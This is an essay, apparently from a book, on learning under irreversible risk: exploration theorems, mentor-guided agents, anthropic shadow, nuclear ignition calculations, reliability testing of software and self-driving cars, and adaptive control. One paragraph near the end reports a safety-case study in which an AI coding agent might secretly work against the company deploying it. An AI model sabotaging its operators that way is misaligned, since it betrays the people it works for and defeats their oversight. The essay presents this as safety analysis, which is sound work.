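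A lineage of mussels or desert plants is like the hundred castaways, because it can lose members and keep adapting. A patient on an operating table is like the lone castaway. Humanity is in the same position when an error would kill everyone, because there is no other civilisation to learn from it.

Much of the theory of reinforcement learning assumes that the agent can recover from every mistake. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) drop that assumption and ask what happens to a thorough learner.

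### The price of trying everything

Their theorem concerns a guarantee called asymptotic optimality. At each step the agent acts, observes the result and receives a reward between 0 and 1. The value of its policy at step t is the expected value of

(γₜrₜ + γₜ₊₁rₜ₊₁ + …) / (γₜ + γₜ₊₁ + …),

where each r is a reward and each γ is the discount weight for that step. The highest possible value is 1. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if the gap between its value and the best possible value shrinks to zero, with probability 1, in every computable environment. A computable environment is one whose probabilities a computer program could work out to any accuracy.

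The guarantee seems modest because it allows the agent to do badly at first, for any length of time. It also compares the agent's performance with the best possible from its current position, so an agent that has fallen into a pit it can never leave counts as optimal if it does as well as possible there.

The theorem also assumes that the true environment has "no heaven", meaning that no course of action leads to near-maximal reward for ever. Under this assumption, the agent will, with probability 1, either cause any given event or lose the ability to cause it. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or without any recognisable opportunity to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation. It avoids destruction but leaves the agent able to do little, like a person who can't get near a road, a kitchen knife or an upstairs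 window.

The proof shows that such an agent has to try everything. Suppose a robot has pressed a red button nine times without any benefit. There is a computable environment that matches its experience so far, but in which the tenth press brings maximal reward forever. A robot that never pressed the button again would miss that reward and so would not be optimal in that environment. Since its guarantee covers every computable environment, it has to press a tenth time. If nothing happens, the same argument applies to the eleventh press, and so on. The no-heaven assumption matters because a robot that already received near-maximal reward would lose almost nothing by ignoring the button.

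The argument works for any sequence of actions that a program can specify, in any recognisable, recurring situation. If one of those sequences has a chance ε of destroying the agent each time, the agent's chance of surviving n attempts is (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a thousand, that chance is 37 percent after a thousand attempts and about one in 22,000 after ten thousand. The agent may explore less and less often, but it can never stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues prove a similar result for a weaker guarantee, which requires only that the average gap shrink to zero.

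One author wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. An asymptotically optimal agent would have jumped to find out. He thought it unlikely that he would fly and never tried, although it bothered him that he might be missing something wonderful.

The theorem does not cover agents that can rule out some computable environments in advance. If a robot's designers have built in the assumption that nothing good ever comes of driving off a cliff, the robot doesn't have to test it. Evolution has given many animals assumptions like this, such as the mouse's fear of open spaces. But an agent that never tests an assumption may never find out that the assumption is wrong. The theorem also gives no time limit for the agent's destruction, which might be billions of years away.

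The theorem also does not apply to an agent that gives up the guarantee. AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent, considers every computable environment, weighs each by its plausibility and maximises expected reward. In a simplified example, one lever always pays 0.5. A second lever pays nothing until some unknown step and 1 at every step after that. The agent assigns a one-half chance to the second lever never paying and a one-quarter chance to it paying from the start. Each step counts for 10 percent less than the one before. Trying the second lever once at the start is worth about 0.59, compared with 0.5 for never trying it, so exploring makes sense. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the chance that it will ever pay falls to one in 103. Another attempt is then worth at most 0.46, so the agent never tries again. It may miss a large reward, but Cohen and colleagues consider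 giving up reasonable when exploration is dangerous.

The theorem is a reason not to aim for a guarantee that a learner will eventually do as well as possible, whatever the world is like. If the learner is to survive, we have to accept that it may never discover some good things.

### Learning from a mentor

If an agent can learn about an action only by trying it, it can't tell whether an untried action would be very good or disastrous, so it needs another source of information. Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which never explores by itself. When it expects to learn a lot, it lets a mentor choose the action. In the long run it does at least as well as the mentor, and the chance that it hands over control shrinks to zero. But Mentee has to consider every computable environment, which no real computer could do.

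Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, look for a guarantee that doesn't require this. By a catastrophe they mean any irreparable harm, including a fatal medical error. In each round the agent meets a situation and either acts or asks the mentor, who shows what he would do. If μₜ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in round t, given that none has happened yet, the chance of getting through all T rounds is

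μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T.

The agent tries to make this product as large as possible. Learning theory usually adds up payoffs instead, and requires only that the average loss per round shrink to zero. A learner that makes 100 mistakes in 10,000 rounds and 1,000 in a million meets that standard, because its error rate falls from 1 percent to 0.1 percent. That standard is inadequate if any of the thousand mistakes could be fatal. Because the chances of surviving each round multiply, an agent with a 99.99 percent chance of surviving each one has less than a 1 percent chance of surviving 50,000.

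Plaut and colleagues measure the agent's regret as the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's own. They first prove that, in general, an agent has to keep asking the mentor for help or it is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. Their proof relies on unrelated situations, where the agent can't use what it learns in one to decide what to do in another.

Suppose a road has 10,000 stretches, each with one safe lane. In the other lane, the risk of a fatal crash rises from zero at either end of the stretch to one in 20,000 in the middle. A mentor knows every safe lane, but knowing the safe lane on one stretch doesn't help predict it on the next. A driver has to pass a million randomly chosen points on this road, and she may ask the mentor about a thousand of them. Her questions cover at most a tenth of the stretches, and she has to guess on the rest. About 450,000 of her guesses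 put her in the wrong lane, at an average risk of one in 40,000. Her chance of surviving them all is roughly one in 77,000, whereas the mentor would certainly survive.

No single guess was very dangerous, and the driver could have known the layout of the stretches beforehand. For any agent that asks in a shrinking share of rounds, there are problems like this in which its regret approaches 1 as the number of rounds grows.

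Two further conditions together make success possible. The first, local generalization, is that advice for one situation is nearly as good in a similar one. If the agent is in situation x and uses the mentor's action for situation x′, its chance of avoiding catastrophe differs from the mentor's by at most

L × (distance between x and x′),

where L is a constant. For example, a 3.1-millimetre spot on an X-ray probably calls for much the same treatment as a 3-millimetre one. The road satisfies this condition too, so it isn't enough on its own.

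The mentor's policy must also be learnable, meaning it belongs to a known and sufficiently simple class of rules. Suppose the agent knows that the mentor brakes whenever an obstacle is closer than some fixed distance. If the mentor brakes at 50 metres, the agent can infer that he would also brake at 20. On the road, by contrast, every combination of safe lanes was possible. One standard measure of simplicity, the VC dimension, is the largest number of cases for which the rules in a class allow every combination of answers. For the braking rules it is 1, since no such rule brakes at 50 metres but not at 20. If the VC dimension is finite, the method works as long as an adversary can't choose each situation exactly. If the Littlestone dimension, a stricter measure, is finite, the method works even when an adversary can.

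The algorithm keeps a weight for each candidate rule and lowers the weights of rules that don't match the mentor's answers. It uses the weights to choose an action, then checks whether the mentor has taken that action in a similar enough situation. If he hasn't, it asks him. The weights keep mistakes rare, and the check limits the harm each one can do. The total regret and the share of rounds with a question both approach zero as the number of rounds grows.

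An agent that has to work for a million rounds uses a stricter test of similarity from the start than one that has to work for a thousand, but this doesn't mean that any one agent becomes safer as it gets older.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to agents that have to earn rewards as well as survive, and whose actions determine what they face next. It measures the agent's regret against a mentor who starts from the same place and acts independently. If the mentor reaches a state of lasting reward and the agent gets stuck in a state with none, the agent's regret grows at every step. Asymptotic optimality would count the stuck agent as a success. The paper proves that any method that reliably avoids catastrophe under local generalization will also earn nearly as much per step as the mentor.

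The price is a large number of questions. Apart from constants and logarithms, the share of rounds with a question and the bound on the added risk of catastrophe both shrink in proportion to

T^(−1/(2n + 2)),

where n is the number of quantities needed to describe a situation. For a million rounds, this expression is about 0.03 if n is 1 but 0.53 if n is 10. A self-driving car would need a very compact description of the road before a bound like this meant much. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the improvement is barely noticeable when n is large, and that a starting set of examples could help considerably. They also assume that the agent can observe its situation fully and measure similarity perfectly. That is a lot to assume about an unforeseen situation, because an agent that mistakes it for a familiar one will not ask.

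### When the mentor doesn't know either

A driving instructor may know that black ice is dangerous without having skidded on it, because other drivers have. Mentors learn from their own experience, from other people's accidents, or from theories that apply to cases nobody has tried. Asking for help therefore moves the dangerous trials to someone else or to an earlier time. If a situation is new to everyone, the mentor can still answer but may be guessing.

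The guarantees don't rule this out, because they compare the agent only with its mentor. An agent that copies its mentor's catastrophic mistake has no regret. Plaut and colleagues (2024) say that a high-stakes application should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that if no such mentor exists, it may be better to avoid the application. That is sensible advice for a hospital considering a robot surgeon, but a hospital facing an unknown disease can't choose to avoid it.

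Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, consider an agent with no mentor that can decline to act. The reward for declining is always 0, while the reward for acting is at most 1 and can be arbitrarily negative. The agent knows that acting is worthwhile in familiar cases, and that the reward changes by at most L for each unit of distance from them. It can therefore try cases just outside the familiar region, where the worst possible loss is small enough to accept, and use the results to decide where to stop. If its cases all come from one fixed distribution, its average loss shrinks to zero.

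This caution fails when every case is far from anything familiar. Suppose L is 1 and the agent faces 100 cases, all at distance 100. In one possible world, acting earns 1 every time, so an agent that never acts forgoes 100. In another, acting earns 1 − 100 = −99, so a single attempt loses 99. The agent can't learn which world it is in by declining. Liaw and Plaut prove that no algorithm can guarantee a good result as such problems get longer, because there is nowhere the agent can explore safely.

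This agent at least has a safe way to do nothing, which the hospital with the unknown disease lacks.

### Letting theories die first

People can sometimes make a dangerous trial on something other than themselves. The American psychologist Donald Campbell called this vicarious selection. In his essay *Evolutionary Epistemology* (1974), he argued that knowledge grows through blind variation and selective retention, but that a substitute for the real danger can do the selecting. A blind man can find a wall with his cane instead of his body. A ship's radar sends pulses in every direction, and the echoes show which courses would hit rocks. A person can imagine several ways across a river and reject most of them without trying them.

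Popper pointed out that an animal may die of a false expectation, while people can state their theories, criticise them and discard the false ones before acting on them. This is the main advantage of an explicit theory for a learner that gets only one chance. The six-legged robot described earlier benefited from something similar, because a simulator had tested millions of gaits before the real robot lost a leg. In the same way, a tetanus vaccine trains the immune system on a harmless version of the toxin.

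A substitute for trying something out is useful only if it resembles the real thing in the respects that matter. For instance, a calculation can rule out a bad plan only if it includes whatever makes the plan bad.

### Two calculations about bombs

In 1942, the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that the heat of a nuclear bomb might set fire to the atmosphere. If the heat made nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, the energy they released might make others fuse, and the reaction could spread around the world. Nobody could settle this by trial and error. Early calculations by his colleague Hans Bethe suggested that it wouldn't happen, and the first bomb exploded in July 1945 without igniting the atmosphere.

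Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the argument in a 1946 report, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*. A nuclear fire can spread only if the burning region gains energy from fusion faster than it loses energy as radiation. They made pessimistic assumptions about how readily nitrogen nuclei react, and still found that losses would exceed gains at any temperature. Even so, they called for more work, because the argument was complicated and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

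In the Castle Bravo test on 1 March 1954, American scientists exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. They expected an explosion equal to about 6 million tonnes of TNT, but it was equal to about 15 million. The bomb's fuel contained two forms of lithium. The designers knew that neutrons would turn lithium-6 into tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily. They treated lithium-7, which made up more than half of the lithium, as practically inert. But a fast enough neutron can split lithium-7 into helium, tritium and another neutron, and the extra tritium and neutrons made the explosion much larger. Radioactive fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon No. 5, whose radio operator died that September.

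In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord observes that American physicists got one of these calculations right and the other wrong, but adds that this doesn't make the chance of igniting the atmosphere one-half. Two cases are too few to give an error rate, and the calculations had different purposes. The Bravo team had to estimate the total energy, so leaving out one important reaction made the estimate wrong. The 1946 report only had to show that the losses were larger than the gains, which didn't require exact figures. Engineers and scientists who can't risk a failed trial have good reason to prefer a limit like this to an exact estimate.

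A limit can still fail if it leaves something out. Pessimistic figures for the nitrogen reaction allow for ignorance about that reaction, but not for a different one that nobody has thought of. The physicists at Bikini survived their omission, so they were able to measure the yield, find the reaction they had missed and correct their later predictions. An equally serious omission in the 1946 report might have left nobody to correct it.

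### What survivors can't find in their records

Hundreds of nuclear explosions in the air have since gone off without igniting the atmosphere. This is reassuring, but if one had ignited it, nobody would have survived to record the result. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that gaps like this make historical records misleading about the worst disasters.

Suppose that a thousand planets have early human populations. Over a million years, each planet has an even chance of an enormous volcanic eruption, and people survive such an eruption one time in ten. About 500 planets have an eruption, and people survive on 50 of those. Later, 550 planets still have people on them, but only 50 of those populations, or 9 percent, will find an eruption in their past. The true risk was 50 percent, which is 5.5 times as high. In general, if P is the probability of the disaster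 and Q the chance of surviving it, the share of surviving populations with a disaster in their past is

PQ / (1 − P + PQ).

As Q approaches zero, this share also approaches zero, whatever the true risk is. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that the historical record can't support any confidence about events that would certainly kill everyone.

They expect the bias to affect dangers that could have destroyed humans or their ancestors, whose probability is quite uncertain, and whose frequency people estimate mainly from traces on Earth. Large asteroid impacts are an example. Few known craters are both very large and recent, possibly in part because a bigger recent impact would have left no one here to look. The major exception is the impact about 65 million years ago that probably killed the dinosaurs. An earlier paper, *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007), argues that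 only a narrow range of impact sizes at that time could have led to modern humans.

Ćirković and colleagues apply their argument to an old worry among some physicists that a collision between particles in an accelerator could destroy the Earth, or even change the structure of empty space. Piet Hut and Martin Rees replied in 1983 that cosmic rays hit the Earth and Moon with far more energy than any accelerator could produce, and that both had survived for 4.5 billion years. Ćirković and colleagues object that people could only have found themselves on a planet that had survived.

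Max Tegmark and Bostrom got around the problem by looking at when planets form. If such disasters were common, people would most likely find themselves on a planet that formed early, before a disaster could prevent it. The Earth formed relatively late, so they concluded that the rate of such disasters is probably below one per billion years.

Critics deny that the shadow distorts estimates of risk. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts that people could never discover a disaster that had wiped out life on Earth, but argues that this doesn't bias what they infer from history. A blog post, *Against Anthropic Shadow*, reaches a similar conclusion, though its author is extremely uncertain about it. The post compares survival to the colour of the sky. If the sky is more likely to be blue where the risk is smaller, people who fully allow for its colour reach the same conclusion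 as people who ignore it.

In the planets example, suppose the chance of an eruption is either 50 percent or 10 percent, and both seem equally plausible at first. People find no eruption in their past. Among populations that still exist, 91 percent would find this if the risk were high and 99 percent if it were low, so the clean record raises the probability of the lower risk only from 50 to 52 percent. But people are also more likely to exist if the risk is low (91 percent) than if it is high (55 percent). If they count their own existence as evidence too, the probability of the lower risk rises to 64 percent. An observer watching safely from another planet would reach the same figure.

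The disagreement is therefore about whether people may count their own existence as evidence. In some cases this seems natural. A prisoner who survives a firing squad has good reason to suspect that the soldiers meant to miss, even though he could never have observed his own death. It is less clear that the same reasoning applies to someone who would never have been born if things had gone differently.

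*A Pin and a Balloon* defends the anthropic shadow against the objection that our existence cancels it out. It argues that all habitable planets share a baseline level of danger, so living on one is not evidence that it is safer than the others. But this reply supports a higher estimate of the danger only if there is a separate reason to think the shared danger is large.

The choice matters most for disasters that nobody could survive. Billions of years without one are good evidence that they are rare if the critics are right, but almost no evidence if Ćirković and colleagues are. Both sides can use evidence that doesn't depend on our having been lucky so far, such as telescope surveys of asteroids that might hit the Earth.

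Neither view makes the past a reliable guide to a new kind of danger. *A Pin and a Balloon* considers the suggestion that natural feedbacks keep the climate stable, which would explain its long habitable past without luck. It argues that these feedbacks might still fail if carbon dioxide rises much faster than it did before.

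## How much testing can prove

Engineers also have to draw conclusions from records that contain no disaster. Before they let a computer fly an aircraft or drive a car, they can run it for a long time and count its failures. They can do this without understanding how it works, which makes testing attractive for neural networks that nobody fully understands. But showing that failures are rarer requires a longer test.

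Suppose a machine fails at a constant average rate of λ times an hour. Its chance of running for t hours without a failure is

e^(−λt).

An engineer wants to show that λ is below some limit r. If the true rate were r or higher, the chance of t clean hours would be at most e^(−rt). She runs the machine until that chance has fallen to 5 percent, which takes

t = ln(20) / r ≈ 3/r.

If nothing has gone wrong by then, she can say with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below r. This means a machine with a rate of r or higher would have failed during the test at least 19 times in 20. It doesn't mean her machine has a 95 percent chance of being good enough. If 999 machines in every 1,000 have a rate of exactly r and one never fails, about 50 of the bad ones will pass along with the good one.

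### Miles and centuries

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. In 2013, American roads had 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles of driving. To show with 95 percent confidence that their death rate is no higher, self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

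This is the minimum distance, and one death during the test would raise it to about 435 million miles. Showing that the cars are 20 percent safer than human drivers, with an 80 percent chance that the test detects the difference, would take 11 billion miles, or about 500 years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not show this by test-driving the cars before release. Crashes are much more common than deaths, so the same comparison of crash rates would take 65 million miles.

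Aircraft have to meet a much stricter standard. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite a requirement of fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. The number of hours that fleets fly justifies this requirement. If 1,000 aircraft each fly nine hours a day for 30 years, they fly about 100 million hours in total, so a system that just meets the requirement still has roughly a 10 percent chance of failing catastrophically somewhere in the fleet.

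A billion hours is about 114,000 years, and the 3/r rule requires three times that. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a stricter target, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. A single machine that met this target would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure. With 10,000 machines running at once, the average time to the first failure would still be 114 years.

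Engineers can sometimes shorten a test by skipping the idle time between inputs. If a program receives one input a day and needs only a tenth of a second to process it, the 1.14 million years of testing shrink to 1.32 years. But a flight control system receives ten or more inputs a second, which leaves little idle time to skip. Faster computers have since made very long simulated tests possible. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) points out that confidence in the results then depends on whether the simulation is accurate and recognises every failure.

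An evolving population can easily accumulate this much running time, since 115,000 animals together live through a billion hours in a year. But natural selection works without anyone having to show beforehand that the next animal will survive.

### An even chance of lasting as long again

Littlewood and Strigini also asked what a clean record should lead someone to expect if she knows nothing else about the machine. They assumed a special kind of ignorance that amounts to treating every failure rate as equally plausible at first. Each clean hour then makes the higher rates less plausible. After t₀ hours without a failure, the chance of lasting another t hours is

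t₀ / (t₀ + t).

A machine that has run for 1,000 hours without failure therefore has an even chance of running for another 1,000, but only a 9 percent chance of running for another 10,000. It must run for a billion hours without failure before it has an even chance of running for a billion more.

Earlier knowledge can improve these odds. In a simple case, it counts as b extra hours of failure-free running, added to t₀ in the formula. Suppose an assessor can test for only 1,000 hours and wants an even chance that the machine will run for another million without failing. Then b has to be 999,000, so before the test she must already have believed the machine had an even chance of lasting almost a million hours. Littlewood and Strigini insist that beliefs this strong need a scientific foundation.

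### What the driving record supports

Waymo's cars have now driven nearly the distance in Kalra and Paddock's simplest calculation. Waymo reports about 271 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in and around Los Angeles, San Francisco, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta.

At the 2013 national rate, about three people would die over that distance, and a fleet with exactly that death rate would have a 5 percent chance of no deaths. The distance is just about long enough to support the weakest claim about deaths, and only if nobody has died. Waymo's headline comparison doesn't settle this, because it combines deaths with serious injuries.

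Waymo reports that its cars had 95 percent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death, a difference of 55 crashes, than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. That implies about three such crashes for Waymo and about 58 for human drivers. Even allowing for luck, Waymo's underlying rate is probably less than a seventh of the human rate, provided the company has estimated the human rate correctly.

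The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research organisation, independently examined an earlier part of the record. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. The researchers counted only crashes that a person would probably have reported to the police. They found 64, a rate per mile 68 percent lower than that of human drivers in the same places. Crashes with injuries were 81 percent less frequent.

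Together, these results are strong evidence that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers do where the cars have operated, and injure people much less often. The cars probably also kill fewer people, but that conclusion depends on a connection between serious and fatal crashes as well as the count of deaths.

The average also hides differences between cities. In the IIHS study, the crash rate was 76 percent lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35 percent lower in San Francisco. It was 4 percent higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Analysts caution that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped (Quartz, 2026). The researchers could not calculate crash rates for other companies' cars because they had no mileage figures for them.

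Waymo built this record by running a public service, so it couldn't have used the record to decide whether to start one. Kalra and Paddock had expected this kind of problem and suggested pilot projects in which companies, insurers, governments and customers share the liability.

### When the road or the car changes

The 3/r rule assumes that future conditions will resemble those in the test, and that the machine will stay the same.

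While both assumptions hold, testing works well against unknown unknowns, because a danger can show up in a road test even if nobody has thought of it. Suppose one mile in 100,000 contains an arrangement of roadworks that no engineer has imagined, and the cars cause one death per 1,000 such miles. This adds one death per 100 million miles, about equal to the total rate for human drivers. A test of 275 million miles would include about 2,750 miles of these roadworks and would have a 94 percent chance of revealing the problem through at least one death.

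But even a perfect test record contains no evidence about this arrangement if cities start to use it only after the test. Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, say that many automated machines work in an "open context", an environment that nobody can specify completely. It includes conditions that designers don't know about, and perhaps could not have known about, and it can change after they finish their work. Predicting a machine's safety there from its past record is a practical case of the problem of induction.

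A fleet can also accumulate miles much faster than relevant experience. If 800 cars drive through the same power cut, they may add thousands of miles to the fleet's record, but only one power cut.

The other assumption fails whenever engineers change the machine. They usually repair a program each time it fails, which should make it more reliable, but the gains get smaller. In one command and control system under test, described by Littlewood and Strigini, the total running time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, while the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. The faults that cause trouble most often tend to appear first, which leaves the rare ones. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

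A repair can also introduce a new fault. Suppose a car's long record points to one death per 100 million miles, and an update has a 1 percent chance of introducing a fault that kills someone every million miles. On average, the update adds another death per 100 million miles, doubling the expected death rate. Three million miles without a death would rule out a fault that frequent, but ruling out one that kills once every 100 million miles would take 300 million.

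Waymo (2026) gave a total of more than 220 million miles at the end of March, and its cars drove roughly 50 million more by the end of June. At that pace, the fleet would need about 16 months to cover Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles. If Waymo changes the software significantly during that time, no single version will have covered the full distance.

Old evidence can still be useful after a change if engineers keep the change small, test the altered part and show that it can't disturb the rest. Littlewood and Strigini recommend physically separating different functions for this reason. But training usually adjusts all the numbers in a neural network at once, so engineers may not find any part that stayed the same. If a network keeps learning while people use it, each hour of its record comes from a slightly different version of the network.

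### How prior evidence shortens a test

An assessor who knows nothing about a system's design would give it an even chance of lasting as long again, but engineers usually know something about the design. Conservative Bayesian methods are meant to let them use that knowledge without exaggerating it. An assessor using them states only the beliefs that her evidence supports and assumes the worst about everything else.

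In their 2011 article, Littlewood and Strigini argue that good design practice and proof are mainly evidence that a program has no dangerous faults at all. They don't show how often it would fail if it had some. Suppose an assessor's evidence gives a probability p that the program is perfect in this sense. In the worst case, a faulty program fails at a rate just above the limit r, because that is the hardest excessive rate to detect. After t clean hours, the chance that the rate is above r is therefore at most

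(1 − p)e^(−rt) / (p + (1 − p)e^(−rt)).

If p is 90 percent, this falls to 5 percent after about 0.75/r hours, a quarter of the time the basic rule requires. The assessor can also be at least 97 percent sure that a program that has run for t hours without failing will run for another t hours without failing.

Sound prior evidence can therefore save a lot of testing, but for the aviation target the test would still take 85,000 years. If the assessor were 95 percent sure before the test that the program was perfect, she could reach the same confidence without testing it. Her confidence would come entirely from what she knew about the design, and she would need a very good reason for it.

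Engineers have also tried to get more reliability from ordinary programs by having separate teams write versions of the same program and using the output that most versions agree on. If each of three versions fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, at least two will fail on only about three inputs in a trillion. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli describe, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 versions on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independence would predict, partly because inputs that are hard for one team are often hard for the others. Diversify-and-filter has the same limitation, because strategies that look different can share a weakness.

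Bev Littlewood and John Rushby make better use of a second program by pairing a complex program with one simple enough to have a good chance of being perfect. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* explains that, in the basic case, the chance that both fail when needed is at most the chance that the complex program fails multiplied by the chance that the simple one isn't perfect. If those two chances are one in 1,000 and one in 100, the chance that both fail is at most one in 100,000. Hard inputs don't undermine this calculation, because a perfect program gets those right too.

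### Whether the evidence has to come from theory

Some prior evidence comes from experience. An engineer may trust a new program because the same team has used the same methods successfully before. Littlewood and Strigini assess how much trust this deserves with the formula used earlier to calculate the chicken's confidence in its next meal. The team would need 998 successes in a row before the formula gave its next project a 99.9 percent chance of success.

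The earlier projects also have to resemble the new one. Littlewood and Strigini ask whether a system that lands an aircraft automatically is similar to one that carries out the pilot's commands electronically, and point out that nobody has a convincing way to measure such similarity. To decide which similarities matter, an engineer needs some theory of why the earlier systems worked.

A mathematical proof can be much stronger than a record of past projects, but it applies only to a description of the program and its surroundings. If the description leaves out something important, the program may fail even if the proof is flawless. A bridge's safety factor can allow for such omissions, but software can rarely have one, because a particular combination of events can make a program fail even without unusual strain.

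Experience alone can therefore support modest claims. For failures as rare as those in aviation, no practical amount of experience before a system goes into use is enough, so strong claims have to rest mainly on understanding why the system won't fail. Explicit theory is necessary here, even if evolution can do without it, because someone has to know that the aircraft is safe before it flies.

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, propose that people who approve the most advanced AI systems should have to show that they understand those systems. Developers can already write a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough to use. A good one used to show that its writers understood the system. Barrett and colleagues worry that it no longer does, because people now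 work under time pressure and AI can produce documents that look coherent without anyone understanding them.

Their method uses a document called the Understanding Basis to explain why the available understanding is good enough for the decision. The document must show that the safety argument is consistent, rests on evidence, and either fits what outsiders know or explains why it doesn't. It must also list the argument's simplifications and show that each is "true enough" for the decision.

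The decision-maker then makes a Personal Understanding Statement. It covers the safety argument, the system in its surroundings, the decision itself and how the decision-maker has framed it. For each, they must show that they can explain, reason, predict, challenge and revise. The statement also lists what they don't understand and whether it matters.

Barrett and colleagues tried the method on a fictional company that makes robots to work alongside people and wants an AI agent to write some of the robots' code. They considered the danger that the agent might secretly work against the company. Applying the method led them to change the decision, the design of the system and the safety argument, which suggests that it can expose weaknesses. They also devised tests of the decision-maker's understanding, but nobody took them. There is no evidence yet that people who pass would make safer decisions,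 or that an assessor could rely on a pass to shorten a test.

Some of the five abilities are also easier to demonstrate than others. Koettlitz, the polar doctor, could explain his tainted-meat theory of scurvy and reason from it, but the theory wrongly predicted that inspecting the tins would protect Scott's crew. A test of understanding would need to include predictions like this, about cases where nobody yet knows the answer, and check them before anyone's life depends on the decision-maker being right.

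## Guaranteeing a system that keeps changing

A safety record describes a machine as people tested it, but a machine that adjusts itself in use may soon be different. Engineers can try to prove beforehand that every adjustment will be safe. They have worked on such proofs since the 1960s in adaptive control, the study of controllers that tune themselves while they run.

The problem arose with the fastest planes of the 1950s, which flew in such varied conditions that no fixed autopilot settings suited them all. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (Annaswamy and Fradkov, 2021) describes an early method, the "MIT rule", which changed a controller's settings in whatever direction reduced the error, much as gradient training does. But the rule could make a machine unstable, especially when the adjustments lagged behind the measurements, so engineers looked for rules they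 could prove stable.

### A proof for an unknown machine

Suppose x is the tilt of a platform that should stay level. Left alone, the tilt changes at the rate x′ = ax. If a is positive, any tilt makes the platform tilt further, faster and faster. A controller adds a push u, so

x′ = ax + u.

An engineer who knew a could set u = −kx, with a gain k larger than a. Then x′ = (a − k)x, and the tilt dies away. An engineer who doesn't know a can let the controller raise the gain for as long as any tilt remains:

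k′ = gx²,

where g is a positive number that sets how fast the gain rises.

To prove that this works, take any number k* greater than a and define

V = x²/2 + (k − k*)²/(2g).

V is never negative, and it becomes very large if either x or k does. Its rate of change is

V′ = xx′ + (k − k*)k′/g = (a − k)x² + (k − k*)x² = (a − k*)x².

Since k* is greater than a, V can never increase, so neither the tilt nor the gain can grow without limit. Because the gain also never falls, it must level off, which it can do only if the tilt fades to zero. The controller doesn't use k*, which appears only in the proof, so the same controller settles the platform for every value of a, measured or not.

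This is a strong guarantee from very little knowledge, but it covers only where the platform ends up. If the gain starts at zero and a is positive, the largest tilt along the way is

√(x₀² + a²/g),

where x₀ is the starting tilt. With x₀ and g both equal to 1, the tilt peaks at 1.4 if a is 1 and at 100 if a is 100. A real platform would have fallen over long before that. Raising g lowers the peak, but nobody can choose a g that keeps it within a given limit without knowing how large a might be.

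The proof also assumes that the push acts in the expected direction. In *Funnel control*, Berger, Ilchmann and Ryan (2023) prove a version in which the strength of the push is also unknown, but its direction must be known. If someone connects the motor backwards, a higher gain makes the tilt worse, and this controller can only raise the gain. Ashby's homeostat could recover from a reversed connection because its switches included settings of both signs.

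Some machines can't be stabilised by any controller of this kind, even if the engineer has the right equation. *A Polynomial Criterion for Adaptive Stabilization of Discrete-Time Stochastic Nonlinear Systems* (2026) considers machines that are subject to random noise and that a controller corrects in separate steps. In the simplest case, the machine's own push grows as a power of its current error, and the engineer knows the power but not the strength of the push. No feedback rule, however it learns, can stabilise such a machine unless the power is below 4, or below 3 if the engineer also doesn't know how strongly the controller's corrections act.

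### What the equation left out

Suppose a steady wind pushes on the platform. The controller can make the tilt small but never quite zero, so the gain keeps rising. Berger and colleagues work out an example in which a is zero and the wind's push approaches 3. At time t the tilt is (1 + t)^(−1/3) and the gain is

3((1 + t)^(1/3) − 1).

If t is in seconds, the gain is about 26 after 15 minutes and about 300 after twelve days, and it never levels off. The tilt approaches zero, as the engineer wanted, but with a gain of 300, a sensor error of only 0.1 would produce a push ten times as strong as the wind.

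One remedy is to hold the gain constant whenever the tilt is within a chosen tolerance. Berger and colleagues prove that the gain then levels off for any disturbance of limited size, even if the designer doesn't know the limit. The tilt ends up within the tolerance instead of at zero, which they consider a minor drawback because the designer can make the tolerance as narrow as they like. However, holding the tilt to 0.1 against a push of 3 requires a gain of 30, and holding it to 0.01 requires a gain of 300.

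Gains that high can be dangerous because a real motor takes time to respond, but the equation assumes it responds at once. In 1985 Charles Rohrs and three colleagues published a counterexample that became notorious among control engineers. The machine in the example follows x′ = −x + 2u, so it settles on its own. The controller only has to make it respond faster, and a gain of 1 is enough for that. According to the equation, every higher gain would be stable too.

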